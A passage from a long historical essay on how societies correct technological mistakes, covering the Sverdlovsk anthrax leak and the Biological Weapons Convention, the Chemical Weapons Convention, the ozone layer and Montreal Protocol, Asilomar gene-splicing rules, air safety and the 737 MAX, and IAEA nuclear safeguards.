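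The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated that it was small, so it could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger. Alibek agreed, saying that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace a filter. PBS reports his view that the death toll could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. That figure is one man's guess, but the wind's direction was clearly a matter of chance rather than safety precautions.

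Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and told British intelligence about it. American officials had suspected Soviet cheating for years, but Wampler and Blanton note that even their accusations had understated the problem. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Russian journalists had begun to question the official story of the outbreak. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He banned the programme that spring. Russian generals kept denying the accident, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

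For nearly twenty years, the largest violator of the Biological Weapons Convention was one of its custodians, and the treaty's own procedures played no part in exposing the violation. South Africa, another member, also ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Nevertheless, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the fact that biological weapons never became widespread as an underlying success, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. That may be right, but it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from military doubts about such weapons. The United States had those doubts and gave up its programme before the treaty existed.

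### Voluntary reports and the failed protocol

In 1986 BWC members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Members face no penalty for reporting late, not reporting or lying, and nobody checks the reports. Through the 1990s fewer than half of the members sent one in any year. The Soviet Union took part while it was still running Biopreparat. Even fewer members have reported on their peaceful cooperation in biology, which they have encouraged one another to do since 2011. *BWC Article X* counts reports from only 12 countries and the European Union.

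Members also asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether inspections could work. In 1993 the group reported that none of the 21 measures it had examined would be enough alone, but that some combinations might be useful. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under this draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

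The negotiators had not settled disputes over technology sharing and export controls, which *BWC Article X* describes as some of the most fiercely contested issues. Several developing countries wanted a committee to promote the sharing of biological technology, and regarded Western export controls as discriminatory. Western governments did not want a treaty against weapons to weaken their controls on equipment that could make them.

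On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no amount of editing could save it. The United States argued that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats, and would threaten export controls. European allies thought a modest protocol was better than none. In September the *New York Times* reported secret American research projects that officials called defensive but that some experts thought came close to breaking the convention. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and they never met again. A working group that members set up in 2022 has reopened the question of verification.

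### Can anyone verify a ban on biological weapons?

Nuclear inspectors look for kilograms of plutonium, which only a few kinds of facility can make. But bacteria multiply, so a tiny hidden sample can replace a stock that inspectors have seen destroyed. Thousands of legitimate sites have machines similar to those used to make biological weapons. A factory can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and its staff may have time to clean the equipment before inspectors arrive.

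Even good inspectors could flag far more innocent sites than guilty ones. Suppose that 5,000 sites could make biological weapons and five are doing so. If inspectors recognise 80% of the guilty sites and wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will flag four guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones. A company wrongly accused of making germ weapons would suffer badly, and governments would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. Supporters of inspection reply that a first warning should lead only to a closer look. If a second inspection of the flagged sites had the same error rates, independently of the first, about three guilty sites and two innocent ones would remain under suspicion.

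Events in Iraq support both sides. UN inspectors caught the government cheating, but it took them four years, and after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 they had far greater powers there than any treaty would give them. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme, but the inspectors checked its import records and found that it had bought far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but it admitted filling weapons with them only after a senior official defected that August.

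More recent proposals are less ambitious. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) accept that nobody can verify all biological research, and that small laboratories might produce weapons as well as large purpose-built ones. They suggest combining national reports, health data, satellite images and occasional visits, and grading each country's compliance on a scale. A scale would distinguish governments that break rules only because they lack trained staff or proper laws from those that cheat deliberately, but it would also make it easier for the cheats to argue their case.

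The American objection in 2001 was stronger for small, well-hidden programmes than for anything like Biopreparat, which would have had to account for tens of thousands of workers and whole factories. Inspectors with a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have drawn the same map as Meselson's team from fresher evidence. The Soviet Union would probably have refused them entry, but the refusal would have been informative.

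### The chemical weapons comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997, has most of what the biological treaty lacks.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| Inspectorate | None | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague |
| National reports | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory, and inspectors check them |
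| Inspection at another member's request | Security Council only, subject to veto | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it |
| Destruction of stocks | Each country's own word | Inspectors watch |

Chemical weapons were easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs tons of them, they do not reproduce, and the factories that make the main ingredients already kept detailed accounts. OPCW inspectors watched eight countries destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The treaty was not the only reason for the destruction, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered most of the ageing American stockpile destroyed. But the inspections gave other countries reliable evidence that the weapons were gone, and no one ever had such evidence for Soviet anthrax.

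Inspectors could not verify weapons that governments left off their declarations. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later held Syria's air force responsible for further attacks with nerve gas and chlorine. Russia declared its stocks destroyed in September 2017. Six months later Britain accused it of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, which Russia denied. The treaty's strongest tool was supposed to be the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, but no member has ever requested one.

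Punishing violations proved harder than detecting them. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation that had blamed Syria. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step forced President Bashar al-Assad to hand over what he had hidden. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in the country, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

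## 1974–2026: ozone, gene splicing, air safety and the conditions for correcting mistakes

Governments that hid nerve gas or anthrax wanted to keep them. By contrast, nobody wanted a hole in the ozone layer, an epidemic from a university laboratory or an airliner crash, and the people whose work risked causing these things had their own reasons to prevent them. Self-correction should therefore be most likely to work in these cases.

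### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are barely poisonous, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they must therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Each atom would then go through two reactions:

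Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it may destroy some 100,000 ozone molecules before another compound traps it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would harm people everywhere, no matter who had released the chlorine-containing gas.

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, issued its first global statement on the danger to the ozone layer in 1975 (WMO 2025). The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and Sweden took similar steps. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 7%. It raised its estimate to over 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 2 to 4% in 1984. As the threat of regulation receded, DuPont,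 the largest CFC manufacturer, stopped looking for substitutes.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had not expected a hole over Antarctica. Scientists later established that ice clouds in the polar winter turn chlorine into a more destructive form.

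Governments agreed to binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had proved what caused the most alarming damage, the ozone hole. Two weeks later, researchers announced the results of flights that tied the hole to chlorine. The protocol took effect in 1989, a governance lag of 15 years for its first members. Poorer countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999.

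### How the Montreal Protocol works

The first cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. The protocol's most useful feature was a quick way to strengthen them. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and members can then speed up the timetable for any listed chemical. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new timetable binds all members six months after formal notification, without further ratification.

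| Meeting | Cut in CFCs required of richer countries | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half | 1998 |
| London, 1990 | All, with a few exemptions | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | All, with a few exemptions | 1996 |

The limits apply to production and to consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore check factories and customs records without counting refrigerators.

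Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol. A country that stayed out would have lost its supplier or its export market, and it could have attracted few factories by letting them avoid the rules. The economist Scott Barrett considers this threat essential to the protocol's success, partly because members rarely had to carry it out.

In 1990 members also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes in poorer countries. China and India joined soon afterwards. Members that miss a target usually get help before they face a penalty. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs in time, the other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped production in 2000.

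Every country has now ratified the protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. It is less certain what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That scenario is too pessimistic, since some governments had acted before the treaty and others would surely have reacted as skin cancer spread.

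James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries were prepared to make the cuts of the late 1980s anyway, so the protocol may have been largely symbolic at first. Their argument is plausible for the United States, where officials estimated that the benefits far exceeded the costs. It is much less plausible for the later cuts in poorer countries, which needed money from the fund.

### Cheating, leaks and the date of recovery

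In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although members of the Montreal Protocol had reported almost no production since 2006. Air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan later showed that 40 to 60% of the increase came from eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam manufacturers there who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government acknowledged only small illegal operations but tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

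So outsiders caught a powerful country's factories breaking the rules, and the breach ended without an inspector entering China uninvited. It still took six years to come to light, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase. Some of the gas remains in foam and will leak out slowly. According to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Montzka did not know how much gas the foam held but thought a large amount could delay recovery by a few more years.

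Members have been slower to close gaps in monitoring since then. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, or on measures against illegal trade. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because air measurements show more of it than countries report emitting. They asked for further scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

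They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, and the EIA had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

The money now also pays for a second correction, the reduction of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Members agreed to reduce them in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all participating countries met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

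An old exemption may be harder to correct. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the chemicals escape, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that, at current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073.

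That date looks inconsistent with the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The leakage study evidently measures recovery differently, since a seven-year delay from 2040 would end in 2047, not 2073. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

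The size of the hole in any one year reveals little about these dates, and the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals is better evidence of recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because a strong polar vortex kept the Antarctic air cold and isolated (CIRES, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026). At its largest it covered about 27 million square kilometres. Newman estimated that it would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

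### Gene splicing

A month after Molina and Rowland's article, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. Biologists had just learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and spread.

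Berg was the lead signatory of the July 1974 letter, which called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, which lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

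The participants decided to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench. Riskier work would need sealed cabinets, filtered air and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. For one category of weakened bacteria, it required that no more than one cell in 100 million preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions.

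The NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979 as the evidence came in. Tests had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. In one set of experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research.

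The governance lag was about two years, the shortest so far, and the rules arrived before any known harm. But they applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Congress debated extending them to private companies but never did. The rules had some force where they applied. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants as a result.

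James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but came to see the whole affair as an overreaction. The precautions delayed some useful research, but scientists had no good way to know in 1974 that the danger was small, and the rules gave them time to find out.

A more serious criticism is that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda so that the meeting could settle the safety questions. Soviet scientists attended, but Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons network, later developed antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax bacteria. This work was close to one of the experiments that Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to postpone. The agreement did nothing to stop a government from pursuing such work deliberately, because it bound only researchers who feared an accident.

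### Air safety

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what height their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same hill and narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, invited pilots to report such mistakes in 1975. Few trusted an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish them. A pilot or controller who makes an unintentional mistake sends in a report within ten days. NASA analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, the reporter can usually avoid a fine or suspension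 by showing proof of the report, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Accident investigation follows a similar principle. Under international rules dating from 1951, its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975, investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the FAA decides whether to require them. Investigators can therefore criticise the FAA without having to defend its earlier decisions. By contrast, Scott Sagan found in his study of American nuclear accidents that the organisation that ran the weapons explained its own failures.

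In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the number of passenger boardings on commercial flights for each passenger killed in an accident or attack.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
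| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40, halving about every nine years. Better engines, radar and flight simulators must explain much of the fall, and the figures cannot separate their effect from that of investigation and reporting. But engineers could only remove faults they knew about, and airlines could only train pilots to avoid mistakes that somebody had reported. The risk still varies a lot from year to year. In June 2025, for example, an Air India crash killed 260 people, including some on the ground.

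### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, show that the air safety system can fail even in a country that helped to set it up. Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so it added software (MCAS) that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty reading could send the plane into a dive. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees.

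On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail. They did not report everything that had happened, and the airline sent the plane out again the next morning. It crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

Investigators identified the software's part in the crash within weeks. The FAA told pilots how to respond and allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The agency's own analysts estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States two days after that.

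Most of the usual conditions for learning were present. The harm was obvious, its source was known, and there had been a near miss. But oversight was not independent enough of Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also depended on Boeing for what it knew about the software. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, but only about a tenth of that was a fine, and most of the rest compensated airlines.

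### Theories of correction

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should make reforms piecemeal. Plans to remake a whole society change so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. People can compare the results of a limited reform with what they expected, and undo the reform if it fails. They also need the freedom to report failure, a freedom that rulers with grand plans tend to suppress. Air safety comes close to this ideal because each crash leads to a few specific changes.

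Popper's method works only when mistakes are small and show up soon, and CFCs met neither condition. A spray can did no detectable damage by itself, and the gas took years to reach the stratosphere. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in such cases of acting either in ignorance or too late. He thought better forecasting would not solve it, because forecasts of social effects are too unreliable. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can detect quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives in use so that no single one becomes indispensable.

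CFCs turned out to be easier to replace in refrigeration than they looked, since manufacturers could sell much the same machines with different gases inside. But even when a society changes its rules and factories quite quickly, the damage can take generations to heal because the gas already released remains in the air. CFC-11 stays there for about 50 years on average, so if all emissions stopped today, a fraction e^(−t/50) would be left after t years, or about half after 35 years.

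Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied how people share resources that anyone can overuse. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders on a common pasture would ruin it unless someone owned it or a government controlled it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom described Swiss villages and Spanish irrigation districts that had avoided such ruin for centuries. In the lasting arrangements, everyone knew who had rights to the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, also kept watch, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences.

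The ozone treaty has several of these features, including a mild response to a first failure. But its members never had the daily contact that helps villagers trust one another. In 2003 Ostrom, Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern wrote that shared resources are easier to govern when monitoring is cheap, outsiders can be kept out and technology changes at a moderate pace. The last condition supports the premise that fast-changing technology is harder to govern, although they derived it mostly from local resources such as fisheries and forests.

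Research on focusing events helps explain why governments often act when they do. These are sudden, harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same moment. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that they drew attention but led to new policy mainly where an organised group already had a proposal ready. After the Virginia crash, American regulators soon required alarms that warn pilots of rising ground, because the device already existed. The ozone hole fits this pattern less well, since it grew over years and negotiators deliberately kept it out of the Montreal talks, though it probably helped them agree on a total ban three years later. Asilomar does not fit the pattern, because no disaster prompted it.

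### What 224 studies of treaties found

The Montreal Protocol might be an exception, and the broadest review of treaties suggests that it is. That review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is the research behind the policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, as Steven Hoffman explained to Democracy Without Borders. They statistically pooled the 82 of higher quality. Their plan, published in advance as *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by field, type of enforcement and study design, which left less room to pick out striking results afterwards.

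Outside trade and finance, most of the treaties failed to achieve their aims. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the results suggested that environmental and human rights treaties may have done more harm than good, and that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. But a useful treaty can appear harmful, because governments often sign such treaties when a problem is already getting worse, and monitors tend to look harder and count more abuses as standards rise.

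The protocol's success would also be hard to detect with this method. Most of the studies compare members with non-members, or the same countries before and after joining. Every country eventually joined the protocol, so there is no group of non-members against which to judge the worldwide fall in CFCs. The treaties that economists and political scientists have evaluated are also not a random sample of the roughly 250,000 in existence.

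The protocol's trade restrictions fit the review's finding in favour of enforcement. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so adding penalties to a weak treaty might achieve less than the comparison suggests. Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through slow legal processes. If so, a treaty without enforcement could still do some good.

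### Testing the conditions

These cases and theories suggest a list of conditions that make correction more likely.

| Condition | Ozone | Gene splicing | Air safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is visible early | Only after eleven years | No harm appeared | Yes |
| Harm is traceable to its source | Yes, by chemistry and air samples | Doubtful, since an infection could look natural | Yes, from wreckage and recorders |
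| Society can survive the first mistakes | Yes, though repair takes decades | Unknown in 1974 | Yes |
| Few people can cause the harm | Yes, a few dozen manufacturers | Yes at first, then thousands of laboratories | Yes, a few large manufacturers |
| Substitutes exist | Yes, once rules seemed likely | Yes, weakened bacteria | Yes, safer designs and procedures |
| Critics are protected | Yes, in universities | Yes, as leading scientists | Yes for pilots, poorly inside Boeing |
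| Rules can be revised | Yes, by vote | Yes, by the NIH | Yes, after each accident |
| Breaches cost something | Yes, lost trade | Yes, lost grants | Yes, though the cost came late for Boeing |

The table covers only problems that societies corrected, so it cannot show how often correction failed under the same conditions. Leaded petrol met two of these conditions, since very few companies made the additive and other ways to stop engines knocking existed from the start. Doctors warned American officials about it in 1925, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. The poisoning was gradual and hard to see, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who showed in the 1960s how much lead people had absorbed, lost industry funding and contracts. Having few producers and a substitute was not enough while the harm was hidden and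 critics could lose their funding.

Climate change is a counterexample. Nobody can hide the warming, and thousands of protected scientists have traced it to its source. Negotiators also copied the structure of the ozone treaties, with a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets in 1997. But the climate treaties had to govern a different kind of industry. Emissions kept rising because almost everyone burns fossil fuels and the substitutes were expensive for a long time.

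Some of these conditions depend on policy as much as on nature. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it in 1986 when regulation looked likely again, so a government that waits for a substitute before regulating may be delaying the substitute. Monitoring stations detected illegal CFC-11, and the promise of leniency led pilots to report their mistakes. Protection for critics can also weaken without anyone repealing a rule, as it did among the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator.

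Rules that are easy to revise carry a risk, because officials can loosen them quickly as well as tighten them. The NIH relaxed its rules after experiments had tested the specific fears behind them. The FAA handed more of its work to manufacturers over many years, partly to save time and money, while the falling death rate made the arrangement look safe. That record was reasonable evidence about the safety of the old designs, but much weaker evidence about the safety of new software.

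Penalties for a breach mattered most when someone could impose them without unanimous agreement. The United States could cut off Cline's grants, and any country could ground the 737 MAX in its own airspace, as China did before the United States was ready to. No member of the Security Council could veto either step. The ozone treaty's rule against members trading with outsiders had a similar effect.

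Correcting mistakes depends on surviving the first ones, and institutions have less control over this condition than over any other. Aviation became safe only after thousands of deaths, and the ozone treaty came after the hole had opened. Gene splicing was the only one of the three cases in which rules came before any harm. But the feared epidemic proved far less likely than scientists had thought, so the case doesn't show whether the same precautions would have stopped a real one.

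## 1991–2026: nuclear inspections reformed, arms limits lost

In 1991 the IAEA discovered that its inspections had missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had not yet built a bomb. Iraq had been a member of the NPT from the start. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found a programme that employed thousands of people, some of them at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had previously had no right to enter.

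Iraq had relied partly on calutrons, which use large magnets to separate the two main kinds of uranium. The United States had given them up after the Second World War because they were inefficient, and few analysts expected anyone to use them again. In June 1991 inspectors waiting outside a military base saw lorries carrying calutron parts leave by another gate. They photographed the lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

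A second weakness of safeguards was that a country could divert declared material between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. It planned to extract the uranium between two visits, and only the Gulf War interrupted the work.

### What the agency changed

In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" of a site a country had not declared, and that it could use intelligence from other governments. Going further required each country's consent. In May 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It made these changes:

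- Governments declare everything connected with nuclear fuel, from uranium mines to waste. This includes research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of sensitive equipment.
- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and other places if they have questions about them. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site.
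- They can take environmental samples at these places by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Laboratories can analyse single particles of uranium too small to see, and a particle with far more uranium-235 than natural uranium shows that somebody has enriched it.

With this information the agency can judge whether a country has undeclared material, as well as checking what it has declared.

The Additional Protocol, which reformed nuclear inspections, took six years to write and much longer to apply. It took effect in most of the European Union in 2004 and in the United States in 2009. More than 140 countries now apply it, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria do not. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

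South Korea provides some of the best evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, months after accepting it, the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated plutonium in the 1980s. Inspections faced a harder test in Iraq, where inspectors returned in November 2002. The following March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded two weeks later, and American search teams eventually confirmed his finding.

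### How inspectors checked South Africa's disarmament

South Africa asked the agency to verify that it had no nuclear weapons left. President F. W. de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the country's six bombs, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but he did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. By then engineers had taken the weapons apart without inspectors present, melted down the uranium cores and destroyed most of the design documents.

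Inspectors used old operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. The first comparison left some uranium-235 unexplained. Further work on the records and the plant's waste reduced the gap to a level consistent with measurement error. Inspectors also examined remaining weapon parts, interviewed staff and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

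This conclusion falls short of proof that South Africa kept nothing, because the uncertainty in years of old records could hide a small amount of nuclear material. It was convincing mainly because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed and let them go wherever they asked. No other country has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, so inspectors have never tried the method with an uncooperative government.

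### North Korea leaves, and a private network sells centrifuges

North Korea challenged the reforms almost immediately. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical separation removes americium, which then builds up again as some of the plutonium decays, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The agency's samples pointed to several dates. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

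Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, largely because China opposed them.

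Detection worked. Inspectors identified North Korea's false declaration within months, and other countries had more than a decade to respond. But no government was willing to fight a war over the programme, and North Korea cared more about the bomb than about trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency has never formally demanded another special inspection.

Some of North Korea's centrifuge technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who had taken enrichment designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. From the late 1980s he and his middlemen also supplied Iran, and later Libya, with parts from workshops in several countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules applied to exporting governments, and Khan's suppliers evaded those rules by making parts where officials did not recognise them or by giving false destinations. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship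 carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, exposed most of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, even though two of its customers, Iran and Libya, were under safeguards. In April 2004 the Security Council ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. The order closed a legal gap without years of ratification, but many governments have been slow to pass or enforce the laws.

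### Iran: a deal that limited enrichment

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then took environmental samples and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Many matched contamination on second-hand Pakistani parts, so Khan's sales helped explain the finding. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions followed.

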